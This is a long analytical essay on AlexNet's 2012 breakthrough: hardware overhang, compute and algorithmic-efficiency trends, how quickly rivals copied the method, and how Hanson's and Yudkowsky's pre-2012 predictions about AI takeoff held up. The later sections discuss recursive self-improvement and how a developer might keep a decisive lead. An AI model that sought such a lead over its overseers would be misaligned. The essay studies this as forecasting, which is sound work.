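Expensive hardware explains why these attempts failed, but not why people kept ignoring networks as hardware became cheaper. Gwern calls this an "epistemic trap" in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for Gwern's 2019 newsletter. When computers are weak and data is scarce, a researcher can do better by building human knowledge into a program, as the Tokyo team did with its hand-designed features. A general method that has to learn everything from data does worse, even if it would win with a thousand times the resources. Few people work on it because its results are poor, which keeps it from improving. Cheaper hardware does not break the cycle at first, because the method's poor record gives nobody a reason to try it again.

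Believers in neural networks could not easily prove the sceptics wrong. With the right techniques, somebody could have built an impressive network on a supercomputer years earlier. But finding those techniques took many failed attempts, and nobody would give believers a supercomputer for that. This changed only when a single graphics card became powerful enough for both the failed attempts and a record-breaking result. Gwern argues that if researchers had known what they were doing from the start, they would have seen "a gradual increase in capabilities from the 1980s".

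A hardware overhang exists when computing power is already cheap and available but no one is using it well, so a new method can improve quickly once it arrives. Deep learning had one in 2012, because the video game industry had paid for the development of powerful GPUs that any laboratory could buy. After AlexNet, researchers could build larger networks by buying more cards and running them for longer, without waiting for better chips.

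The compute figures give a rough idea of how much slack there was. At the faster rate, training compute grew about 80-fold in the three years after AlexNet. At the pre-2010 rate, which roughly followed improvements in chips, it would have grown about threefold. The remaining increase, roughly 25-fold, came from using more hardware, running it for longer and choosing more suitable chips. Some of this depended on new money, so not all of it was overhang, but compute would have grown much more slowly if researchers had waited for better chips.

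Given the overhang, the neglected method's falling error in the two-method example is best understood as what someone could have achieved each year with the hardware on sale, if enough people had worked on the method. Few people did, so for much of the time there was no actual series of results with error falling by 35% a year. The hardware did improve steadily, mostly for people playing games.

Gwern's account explains why a good method can look bad for decades, but a bad method would look bad too. Every field has neglected ideas whose supporters believe that more resources would vindicate them, and most people never hear about the ones that got the resources and still failed. The claim that no earlier success was possible is also hard to test. Gwern thinks that inventing backpropagation (the algorithm that works backwards through a network to adjust its weights) decades sooner would have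 made little difference, because there was too little computing power to run it. As an example, Gwern notes that researchers had already proposed the shortcuts used in Microsoft's 2015 entry in the 1980s, to no effect. The example is suggestive, but a single case does not prove that every such idea would have come too early.

There is better evidence for the central point. Gwern cites language studies going back to 2001 in which "the curves cross". A neural method does worse than other methods on small datasets but better once there is enough data. These studies compared methods directly, so the crossing was observed, not just inferred from history.

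### Is the smooth curve only visible afterwards?

A critic can object that almost any event looks smooth on some graph. After the fact, we can plot error, compute, money, papers or the logarithm of each, and keep whichever gives a straight line. The smoothness then reflects our choice of graph and would not have helped anyone predict the event.

Yudkowsky has made this complaint about graphs of Moore's law. Moore's law is usually the claim that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people also use the name for growth in computer speed or in the number of calculations a dollar buys. These measures have often moved together, but someone who can switch between them can keep the line on the graph straight for longer than it would stay straight with any one measure.

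The compute record has this problem. AlexNet was only 15 months ahead of trend, but that trend includes systems built as late as 2022, so nobody could have drawn it in 2012. Extending the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to systems from before 2010 gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations for late 2012. AlexNet used more than 800 times as much compute as that line predicts, which is a lead of about 17 years at the old rate of growth. Including the seven systems from 2010 and 2011 reduces the lead to about 11 years.

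Both leads are longer than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But those seven systems make a large difference, which shows that growth had already sped up before AlexNet, so the leads don't make AlexNet itself a ten-year jump in compute. Still, an observer in 2009 who trusted the trend would have badly underestimated training compute in 2012.

Gwern similarly concedes being unable to remember any graph of neural networks' performance that would have shown what was coming, and asks which graph a sensible person should have believed. If no such graph existed, the steady progress was real but gave little warning.

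One remedy is to name the measure in advance. The researcher Carl Shulman did this in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript of their discussion. He thought that, as measured by chess ratings and scores on defined benchmarks, software had improved at a rate comparable to hardware and had not made ten years' progress in one. He said he would change his mind if scores for automated programming or difficult mathematics showed a huge kink caused by one group's discovery rather than by larger inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were more likely on his own view, but he did not think they would need a discovery much bigger than the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

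ImageNet's top-5 error passes this test. The organisers chose it in 2010, before anyone knew who would win, and kept it. On that measure, AlexNet was a jump of a few years' progress. The measures that make the win look smoother, such as error per doubling of compute, came later. They can still explain the win correctly, but they are weaker evidence that someone could have predicted it.

### What measured algorithmic progress can show

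Researchers have also tried to measure algorithmic progress, meaning how fast the methods themselves improve. They usually fix a level of performance and measure how much less compute each new method needs to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet's performance as the fixed level. By 2019, researchers could match it with 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

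Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made another estimate for ImageNet in 2022, using a statistical model that separated the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months, and contributed about as much to progress as extra compute did.

Earlier work on other problems also found fairly smooth improvement. Hernandez and Brown quote a 2013 study in which Grace examined chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small steps. Grace warned that these figures were probably optimistic, since people notice and measure the problems on which progress is quick.

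This evidence doesn't show whether AlexNet itself was a large step, because both ImageNet estimates begin in 2012 and measure the improvements that followed it. They also measure how little compute new methods need to do an old task, but a critic of smooth trends cares more about whether an old method could do a new task with enough compute.

This question comes up in Yudkowsky's 2021 essay attacking forecasts of AI that start from the computing power of brains. *Moore's Law*, an online page that summarises the essay, describes it as a dialogue in which an imaginary spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replies that its forecast already allows for algorithmic progress, by assuming that the compute needed halves every two or three years. The summary contrasts this kind of progress with a shift between paradigms. A steady rate of halving describes the refinement of an existing method, but may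 not describe the arrival of a different one. If the old method could never do what the new one does, no multiple of compute would express the difference.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested something close to this on language models. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed well-known improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Including other studies' findings on improvements they did not test, the total was still below a hundredfold.

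They found most of the missing gain in larger models. The team compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of models in 2017, the team estimated that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

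The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows. Suppose an old method's loss, minus the part no model can remove, is a/C^α, where C is its training compute, and a new method's is b/C^β. If β is larger than α, the new method improves faster with scale. To match an old model trained with compute C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(α/β), so its advantage, the old method's compute divided by its own, is proportional to C^(1−α/β). If α is three quarters of β, for example, the advantage grows tenfold whenever the old method's compute grows 10,000-fold. The advantage shrinks as compute falls, and at a small enough scale the new method is worse.

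This is the same crossing as in the two-method example, with compute in place of years. It supports the first step in Gwern's trap, because a method that scales better can look unimpressive in a small test. It also partly answers Yudkowsky's question. In these experiments the old method could match the new one, but the extra compute it needed kept growing as the level of performance rose.

Gundlach and colleagues' findings make it harder to treat smooth algorithmic progress as a sign that many small ideas are at work. They estimate that two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and the compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year. Anyone who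 measured efficiency at the frontier would therefore have recorded steady improvement, even in years when nobody discovered anything. Much of that improvement would have disappeared if they had used an early Transformer as the reference instead of an LSTM.

A single large discovery can therefore show up as a smooth trend, unlike in the two-method example, where steady trends show up as a jump. We can't tell from smooth growth in measured efficiency whether it came from one large discovery or from steady progress.

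Applying these numbers directly to 2012 would be risky. The team's models had at most 29 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet, and the large gains come from extrapolating far beyond that size. The experiments also used text. A similar comparison between convolutional networks and the hand-designed features of 2011 would be much more directly relevant to AlexNet.

Other recent work leaves open how the benefit of a better method depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates many models on a single measure of ability and assumes that a better method adds the same amount of ability at every level of compute. It acknowledges that better methods might instead make ability rise faster with compute, and defers the size of that effect to future research.

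In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. They think the usual model behind such figures is wrong, because better methods have helped most at large scale. They suggest this may be because growing compute gave researchers a reason to look for methods that would work well with more of it. If so, the cheap GPUs available before 2012 may have influenced which ideas researchers looked for, as well as making old ideas practical.

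## How quickly did others adopt the method, and did the winners keep their lead?

The share of teams using a deep neural network in ImageNet's labelling contest rose from one of six in 2012 to 16 of 18 in 2013. These counts come from the short descriptions of each team's method on ImageNet's results page for 2012 and in its *Results of ILSVRC2013*. Many teams entered several versions of their programs, and the share of entries using deep networks rose from 2 of 16 (13%) to about 50 of 59 (about 85%).

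Russakovsky and colleagues report that almost all teams used convolutional networks in 2014, though some descriptions from that year are too short to classify. GPU use is a rough check on this. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that 4 entries used GPUs in 2012 and 110 did in 2014. The 4 were probably all from Toronto, which made two entries in each of two tasks. In 2014, 36 teams made 123 entries, so about nine in ten entries used GPUs.

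The older methods were still improving when people abandoned them. In 2013, a National University of Singapore team's entry that used only hand-designed features had a top-5 error of 22.4%, compared with 26.2% for the best such program in 2012. That improvement was bigger than the one between the 2010 and 2011 contest winners, but the older methods were still six points behind AlexNet's result from the year before.

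The results of three established teams show the switch from the inside.

| Team | 2012 error | 2013 error | 2014 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 27.0% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| Tokyo | 26.2% | 24.4% | 18.3% |

The Amsterdam, Oxford and Tokyo teams all used hand-designed features in 2012. By 2013 Amsterdam had switched to convolutional networks for its main entry. Oxford built both kinds of program that year. Its program based on hand-designed features had an error rate of 23.1%, its convolutional network had 17.7%, and the two combined had 15.2%. In 2014 Oxford used only convolutional networks and came second. Tokyo, the runner-up in 2012, kept using hand-designed features in 2013 and fell far behind.

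The method was easy to try, but getting a good result took some skill. Seven of the 16 teams that used a neural network in 2013 did worse than AlexNet had done a year earlier, and three of those seven had error rates of 25% to 26%, about the same as the Tokyo team's in 2012 without one.

The switch took longer in object detection, a task the organisers added in 2013. Programs had to find every object from 200 categories in each photograph. Amsterdam won the first year with a mean average precision of 22.6%, relying mainly on hand-designed colour features and using a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. A year later Google won the version of the task that allowed outside training data, reaching 43.9%, and most of the leading entries relied on convolutional networks.

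### Other fields and the research literature

Deep learning began to change speech recognition before computer vision. Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia GPUs in 2009, and the results were so good that Hinton told a conference of a thousand researchers to buy the cards, according to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. About three years later, in 2012, Google put a deep network into Android's voice search.

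Machine translation moved to neural networks later than computer vision did. In 2014 Sutskever and two colleagues at Google described a neural network that translated English into French slightly better than a standard statistical system. Google began switching its public translation service to neural networks in late 2016.

| Task | Early success | Widespread or commercial use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
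| Labelling photographs | October 2012 | November 2013 | 13 months |
| Object detection | October 2012 | 2014 | About 2 years |
| Speech recognition | 2009 | 2012 | About 3 years |
| Machine translation | 2014 | Late 2016 | About 2 years |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two concern contest entries and the others concern products for millions of users. The starting date for detection is also early, since AlexNet only showed that networks could label photographs, not locate objects in them. Still, each change took one to three years after someone had a convincing result.

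Deep learning spread more slowly through the wider research literature. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, examined more than 130,000 computer science papers from a large online archive. They used an algorithm to find groups of words that tend to appear together, and counted a paper as deep learning if it contained enough words from groups such as the one that included "neural network". Deep learning's share rose from 3% of papers before 2012 to 15% afterwards. The 15% figure is an average over several years in which the share was still rising, so it understates the level by 2018. It also covers all of computer science, including subjects that had less use for the method, such as logic and programming languages, although the share rose in virtually every subject.

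In *A narrowing of AI research?*, the same group (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) looked at AI research alone and found that 94% of the AI papers in the archive dated from after 2012, and 60% from after 2018. In the first half of 2020, AI papers made up a fifth of all papers posted there, across all sciences. The share of AI research on computer vision and language grew, while the share on topics tied to symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules, shrank. Some of the growth in AI papers came from the archive's rising popularity among computer scientists, so the figures overstate how much AI research grew.

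Hsu (2025), a historian at the Computer History Museum in California, writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did after it. Hsu does not say by what year this had happened.

### What the Toronto team released and sold

Training AlexNet took five to six days on two gaming cards, according to NVIDIA (2015), but designing the network took much longer. By Hsu's account, Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet in 2011. Krizhevsky extended cuda-convnet, his existing program for training convolutional networks on GPUs, to run on more than one card. He spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Anyone who read the team's paper could skip most of that work.

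Other teams adopted the method at once. A group at Berkeley rebuilt AlexNet from the paper for the 2013 contest and put its version online for anyone to use. Its error was 19.2%, compared with 18.2% for a single Toronto network. The Berkeley group attributed the difference to leaving out one step, varying the colours of the training photographs. The Singapore team thanked "Alex" for sharing the core code, and a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security built its entry on cuda-convnet.

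The exact program that won in 2012 stayed private for more than twelve years. Google acquired it when it bought the team's company, and the Computer History Museum negotiated with Google for five years before publishing it in March 2025. Until then, many of the programs people used under the name AlexNet were recreations based on the paper. Not having the original code hardly slowed anyone down, which suggests that the description of the method and the general training software mattered more.

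The company, DNNresearch, had no real assets except its three members. The Chinese technology company Baidu first offered Hinton $12 million. *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz, describes how Hinton then ran an auction from a hotel room near Lake Tahoe, taking bids by email from Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up. Google won with a bid of $44 million. Marginally Interesting (2014), a machine learning researcher's blog, dates the purchase to March 2013, about five months after the contest.

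For a while it seemed Google might keep the method to itself by hiring the people who understood it. In January 2014 it reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) quotes an estimate by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, that there were only about 50 deep learning experts worldwide, about a dozen of them at DeepMind. With the three from Toronto, Google had roughly 30% of the total, not counting any other experts it had hired. Google could also offer researchers far more computing power. Peter Norvig, then a research director there, recalled asking Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

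Google hired only some of the leading deep learning researchers. Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to run its new AI laboratory, and Amazon and Microsoft were recruiting too. The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus counts six companies in the "arms race" for AI researchers that followed. Google also lost some of the researchers it had. MIT Technology Review listed Andrew Ng among the people who had joined Google, but he was soon leading research at Baidu, as The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* notes. Sutskever left Google after a few years to help found OpenAI.

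The supply of experts also grew quickly. Bengio, who stayed at the University of Montreal, planned to increase the number of graduate students he trained from four to 15 in 2014. Many of the teams that used deep networks in the 2013 contest had worked on other methods until the year before.

### How long the lead lasted

The organisers published the next results on November 14, 2013 (ImageNet, 2013), about 13 months after AlexNet's win. Nine teams had a lower error than AlexNet's 16.4%, and eight of them also beat its 15.3% entry, which had used extra training photographs.

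The winner was Clarifai, a new company whose entry listed only Matthew Zeiler. Zeiler's network had 65 million parameters, slightly more than AlexNet, and took ten days to train on one GPU. It used dropout, as AlexNet had, and trained on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the photographs. The main change was how Zeiler chose the design. He had developed a way to visualise what a network had learned at each layer, and he used it to find which features of a design made it perform well. One such network had an error of 12.5%, almost a third lower than a single AlexNet. Averaging the outputs of several brought the error to 11.7%.

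Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did not enter in 2013, so the contest results don't show how good their latest unpublished network was. Being at the university where the breakthrough happened was evidently not enough to win the related detection task. Three other Toronto researchers entered it with convolutional networks and scored 11.5%, about half the winner's 22.6%.

The best error from any team other than Toronto's fell from 26.2% to 11.7% in 13 months. If it fell by the same percentage each month, it passed Toronto's 2012 result of 16.4% after roughly seven or eight months. The decline was probably less steady, since many teams must have spent the first few months learning to train networks at all. Toronto's lead over other public results therefore lasted between half a year and 13 months.

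At their old rate of progress, the older methods would have needed roughly 7 to 13 years to reach AlexNet's error rate, but teams that switched methods needed about one. The number of years of past progress a jump represents is therefore not a measure of how long the leader will stay ahead, because rivals can copy the new method instead of improving the old one.

No later winner led by as much as AlexNet, which made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up. Clarifai made 9% fewer than Singapore in 2013, and Google made 9% fewer than Oxford in 2014. At the pace the winning error fell between those two years, a 9% lead amounted to about two months of progress. Toronto, Clarifai, Google and Microsoft each took first prize once from 2012 to 2015. In 2017, another new network, SENet, brought the error down to 2.25%. By then the organisers regarded the task as finished and retired it, according to *Introduction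 to Computer Vision* (2026).

The 2014 result is the best evidence that buying the Toronto team did not give Google a lasting advantage. Google had employed the team's three members for more than a year and had far more computers than any university. Yet two researchers at Oxford, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, came within 0.7 points of Google's error and beat it at locating objects. They then publicly released their two best networks, so any other group could start from close to the record (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*). Google might have had a better system that it did not enter, but nothing in the next year's results suggests that it did.

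Research also spread geographically, at least at first. Klinger and colleagues (2018) found that the leading countries' and regions' share of widely cited deep learning papers dropped suddenly around 2012 and then rose again. They had expected this, because newcomers can often enter a new technology before large centres come to dominate it. But they found much the same pattern in computer science as a whole, so deep learning may not have caused it.

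### What a lasting lead would have required

On the sudden-jump view, one advance helps the leader make the next, so the leader moves further ahead before anyone can copy the first. Whether this happens depends on how long rivals take to copy an advance and how much it speeds up the leader's research in the meantime.

Suppose rivals take eight months to copy each advance. If the advance does not affect the speed of research, the leader stays at most eight months ahead. If it triples the leader's speed, the leader does work that would previously have taken 24 months before its rivals have the same tools. If that work produces still better tools, the gap keeps growing, and the delay in copying becomes decisive.

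A small team made a large advance with AlexNet, but its advantage spread to others. This counts against the idea that a clever new design is enough by itself to keep a small team ahead. However, AlexNet could not help design its successor, so the years after 2012 show how long others took to copy the method, but almost nothing about how much faster a team would advance if its system could do research.

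### Do the conditions that made copying easy still hold?

In 2012 the winners published their method, every team could use the same data, and the hardware was cheap. People who knew how to make the method work could also change employers. Most of these conditions have weakened since.

Publication is the clearest case. In their study of AI research, Klinger and colleagues asked why companies in the 2010s published so much that could help their rivals. They suggested that openness attracted talented researchers, that methods were worth most to whoever had the data and computers to use them, and that the largest companies were in adjacent markets and competed little directly. A better image recogniser could improve Google's search engine and Facebook's social network without either company taking the other's customers. The last reason no longer applies to companies that sell access to rival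 AI models, because the method is now a large part of the product.

In 2014, ImageNet's results page used a special colour to mark teams that chose not to reveal their method. By 2023, such secrecy had become normal among leading AI developers. OpenAI's technical report on its language model GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, training data, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety.

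Shared training data has also become less common. ImageNet gave every team the same photographs and test, so a newcomer could see exactly how far behind it was and whether a change had helped. Developers of leading language models collect and filter their own training data, and they rarely say what is in it. Public tests still exist, but developers usually don't release the training data behind a high score.

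The biggest change since 2012 has been in cost, and only well-funded organisations can now repeat a frontier training run. Krizhevsky's whole computer cost about $1,500, so a graduate student could repeat his result at home. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, over 60,000 times the price of that computer.

A rival that spends less can still reach the leader's results later, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. At the rates already described, the compute behind notable models grows about fourfold a year, and better methods halve the compute needed about every nine months. Together, these trends increase the effective compute of a leading developer's training runs about tenfold a year. A rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute but knows the same methods would be about a year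 behind. One with half as much would be between three and four months behind. These figures are rough because the nine-month estimate is based on the compute needed to match a fairly weak old model. They also depend on methods spreading freely, and a rival without access to the leader's discoveries would be further behind.

The movement of researchers between employers has not obviously slowed. Sutskever, who had gone from Toronto to Google to OpenAI, left in 2024 to found another AI company. Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that no technical report contains. High salaries can slow this movement but have not stopped it.

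Despite the greater secrecy, rivals can catch up quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published a paper on how it trained R1 and released the model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers could run it. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million, not counting research and earlier experiments. At the end of 2026 the best models with freely available weights were still only some months behind the best commercial ones.

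OpenAI's public lead with o1 lasted about four months, less than Toronto's with AlexNet. But the two leads are not quite comparable. The Toronto team published soon after it had its result, whereas a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, so its public lead can be much shorter than its lead in capability.

DeepSeek's success also suggests that rivals can learn a lot without a paper. Once a company releases a product, they know the goal is achievable and can test how well the product works, which helps them decide what to try and when to stop. In 2012 rivals also had a full description of the method. Today they often don't, but what they learn from the product has still been enough for competitors with good researchers and plenty of money. If a company kept its best model for its own research, rivals wouldn't have that information either.

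## What had each side predicted before 2012, and was it right?

Hanson and Yudkowsky held most of their debate in late 2008, about four years before AlexNet, so neither could have fitted his theory to the result. Neither predicted a breakthrough in image recognition, but both made claims about what AI progress would depend on. We can compare several of these claims with how deep learning turned out.

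### What Hanson expected

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's *Robin Hanson*. He expected AI to improve as most technologies do, through very many small contributions. He told Yudkowsky that insight mattered, but that "some systems can just be a mass of details" that somebody has to master.

In the debate, Hanson defended Cyc, a database of facts about the world that people enter by hand. To record that Bob works as an engineer, somebody links an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers through the relation "works as". A separate program then draws conclusions from chains of such facts. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written EURISKO, a 1980s program that could improve parts of itself but eventually stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight. Lenat's explanation, which Hanson called reasonable, was that "AIs learn slowly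 now mainly because they know so little".

Hanson therefore predicted that AI able to use Cyc would be feasible "well before AIs that can parse and use random human writings", and he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge.

Hanson also expected different projects' designs to converge. New technologies tend to start out in many forms and then settle on one that later seems obvious, as cars did after some early ones ran on steam. Once AI did the same, projects could easily use each other's improvements. He also had a historical reason for optimism. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily by then.

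### What Yudkowsky expected

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning weeks or hours. He thought it would come from a better design, and that "architecture is mostly about deep insights". In a 2011 in-person debate with Hanson, he estimated that about ten insights were still missing. He thought a small group might find them. In 2006 the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works) was asking on its website for money to build a self-improving AI.

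He did not think this would take much hardware. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996".

Yudkowsky thought AI systems would find it hard to share what they had learned. Two programs that each formed their own concept of an apple would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Improvements in design would not spread between projects either, at least while every project used an incompatible design, as they did in 2008. He added that competitors share less when they see themselves as racing for a single prize, and that AI projects with different values would have less reason to share their work than Engelbart had to share the mouse with other scientists.

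In Yudkowsky's account, self-improvement takes off only above a threshold of ability. An AI too weak to understand its own design gains nothing from being able to edit it, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being able to rewrite its brain. Above the threshold, each improvement makes the next easier to find. He wrote that the resulting curve is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

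### What they wrote about neural networks

Yudkowsky's early posts are dismissive of neural networks. In 2007 he wrote that everyone outside the field suggests them when asked for a revolutionary idea, and added, "Still no general intelligence." In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", posted on 17 November 2008, he attributed their reputation to clever marketing and pointed out that they had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, and he told a reader in the comments, "I'm no fan of neurons."

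But the 2008 post is more careful than its tone suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that the 30 years of failure did not justify any particular conclusion. He thought backpropagation worked well on many practical problems, and that neural networks rested on deeper mathematics than logical systems did. He predicted that the old logical systems would never lead to a general AI, even on a moon-sized computer, but made no such prediction about neural networks. He complained that people treated the two approaches as the only choices, when they were "just two different designs out of many possible ones", in the words of the summary that MinibearRex (2012) posted with *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*.

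He also objected to the argument that an artificial network will be intelligent because brains are networks too. He thought the resemblance was about as close as that between a voodoo doll and its victim. But he was impressed by a walking robot that was controlled by about 20 artificial neurons and learned to run in about a minute. Its builders had given each neuron its own equation and knew how the whole thing worked.

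His preference for designs people understand was least reliable for predicting what would work. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a post of 7 December 2008, he attacked the hope of building a mind without knowing how minds work. A reader on a later discussion page, *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, objected that machine learning does this all the time: "You can build things you don't understand." AlexNet was a good example. Its designers chose the layers and the training procedure, but the values of its 60 million weights were set by training.

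Yudkowsky's defenders say that he was attacking a bad argument for neural networks and never claimed that the networks would fail. His 2008 book chapter on AI risk gives this some support, since it listed neural networks among the techniques that had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades". He worried that researchers would end up with mature, powerful methods that were too opaque to make safe, which is roughly what happened. Still, a reader persuaded by his posts in 2008 would not have gone to work on neural networks, and would have been surprised by the 2012 breakthrough.

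A reader who shared Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc would too. Hanson did not ridicule neural networks the way Yudkowsky did, but he praised a system of almost the opposite kind, in which people typed in knowledge as symbols and could read it back.

### How the predictions turned out

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn went through the debate and its sequels up to 2013, looking for predictions that later evidence could settle. For each one, 1a3orn asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

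| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will designed AI come before brain emulation (running a scanned human brain as software)? | Slightly more likely not | Yes | Yudkowsky, but weak evidence |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Will better methods spread between projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
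| Does progress need a lot of compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | Yes | Much less | Unclear |
| Will a few insights be enough? | No | Yes | Unclear |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, though a reader could reasonably call it anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Many commenters disagreed with individual verdicts, and some of their objections are good.

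Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc. He had suggested testing any AI that supposedly knows things by replacing all its English words with meaningless symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well. Cyc could still count and check some logic, but it would lose its apparent knowledge of the world. A commenter on Hanson's post asked whether Yudkowsky really imagined an AI ignoring curated databases and going straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web. Developers later trained language models in almost exactly that way, without using Cyc.

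One commenter went further and argued that if Hanson's model were right, deep learning should not have worked at all, because intelligence would need a lot of custom engineering for each skill. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's post about Cyc, which endorsed coding knowledge by hand until programs knew enough to read and learn for themselves. AlexNet started from raw pixels and beat programs that used features designed by experts. The criticism is less fair to Hanson's wider position, because he allowed that other architectures might work better than Cyc's, and his argument about the value of knowledge did not depend on people typing it in.

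The result on knowledge itself is mixed. AlexNet learned from more than a million photographs that people had labelled, and language models learn from a large part of everything people have written. In that sense content mattered as much as Hanson thought, although he was wrong about how AI would get it. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. He took this as evidence that centuries of accumulated human skill are not much of an obstacle to AI. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without such content. Go has simple, fixed rules, so a program can generate its own experience by playing itself. When DeepMind moved on to the video game StarCraft II, which has hidden information and far more possible moves,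 it started its program off with human games. Labelling photographs is even less like Go, because a program can't learn what people call a dog by playing itself.

#### Compute and insight

Hanson's best prediction came in a 2011 essay, written after the live debate: "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously." This very closely matches what happened a year later, when three people won ImageNet with AlexNet. They used a type of network about twenty years old and trained it on two gaming cards. The next part of the passage fits less well, because Hanson credited most recent successes to combining many small contributions, while AlexNet owed its win to one fairly simple system.

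Some commenters defended Yudkowsky on compute. One imagined sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008, and expected the papers to help more because people who knew which algorithms worked could have bought or built the hardware.

Whether sending the AlexNet paper back in time would have sped up progress depends on how far back it went. Researchers could already train large networks on graphics cards by 2009, the year ImageNet came out, so a copy arriving then might well have brought the result forward by a few years. In 1990 it would have been of little use, because no researcher could have afforded the computing power. Backpropagation was likewise known long before researchers could afford to use it at that scale. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?" Yudkowsky marvelled that people had needed 17 years, from 1957 to 1974, to find something so simple. Another 38 years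 then passed before AlexNet, in large part because computing power was not yet cheap enough.

Another commenter pointed out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and that by 2023 a fairly good language model could run on a laptop. This makes Yudkowsky's desktop estimate look less absurd. 1a3orn answered that the small models were much worse than the large ones, and that a mind as capable as a human's would also have to keep learning. Yudkowsky was also estimating what is possible, not what people would build first, so deep learning's heavy use of hardware cannot refute his estimate. The record does count against the expectation that people would reach powerful AI through clever design before they reached it with a lot of hardware.

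Whether progress has come from a few insights or many is harder to judge. 1a3orn cited a remark by Altman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. A commenter replied that most of the difference was compute, and that somebody would soon match GPT-4 with simple code and at most two new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes account for most of the gains they could reconstruct, which seems to support Yudkowsky. But those gains depended heavily on growing compute, which is closer to Hanson's view, so the evidence doesn't clearly favor either man.

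#### Sharing and self-improvement

Hanson was right that methods would spread. Within about a year of AlexNet's win, most ImageNet teams had switched to neural networks, and the Transformer later became the usual design for text and much else. Yudkowsky had said that improvements would not spread between projects if they kept using incompatible designs. His reasoning was better than his forecast, because projects stopped using incompatible designs. His remark about competitors racing for a prize has also held up, since the leading developers now publish little.

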